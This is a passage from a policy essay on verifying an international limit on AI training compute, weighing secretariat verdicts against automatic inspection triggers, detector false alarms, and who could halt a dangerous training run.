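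Letting the secretariat issue verdicts would save some time, but a powerful state could still reject them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead suggest automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern of computing would start an inspection without any government making an accusation. They argue that formal challenge inspections tend not to happen when the suspect has a powerful ally. Governments could also agree in advance on other responses, such as closer monitoring or loss of market access, both of which Daley recommends.

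An automatic trigger would keep the secretariat out of the final judgment without making everyone wait for a vote. It would work only if false alarms were rare, but the detector that Kimpson tested on a single chip would raise far too many false alarms at a site with thousands of chips. The trigger would need several kinds of evidence to agree, such as power use and network traffic, and the operator would need a fast way to explain an innocent cause.

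With a numerical limit, reporting a measurement also comes closer to judging compliance. When the IDC reports a small seismic event, governments can reasonably disagree about whether it was a nuclear test. If an AI centre reports that a run used three times the permitted compute, give or take 10 percent, it has in effect announced a violation. The accused state would dispute the measurement, and the secretariat would have to defend it. Leaving the formal verdict to governments would therefore protect the staff much less than it protects the IDC.

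Sharing data without verdicts may be acceptable for an agreement meant to give rivals early warning, because each government would decide for itself how to respond. An agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from being built would need someone with authority to stop the training run, and sending data to governments would not give anyone that authority.
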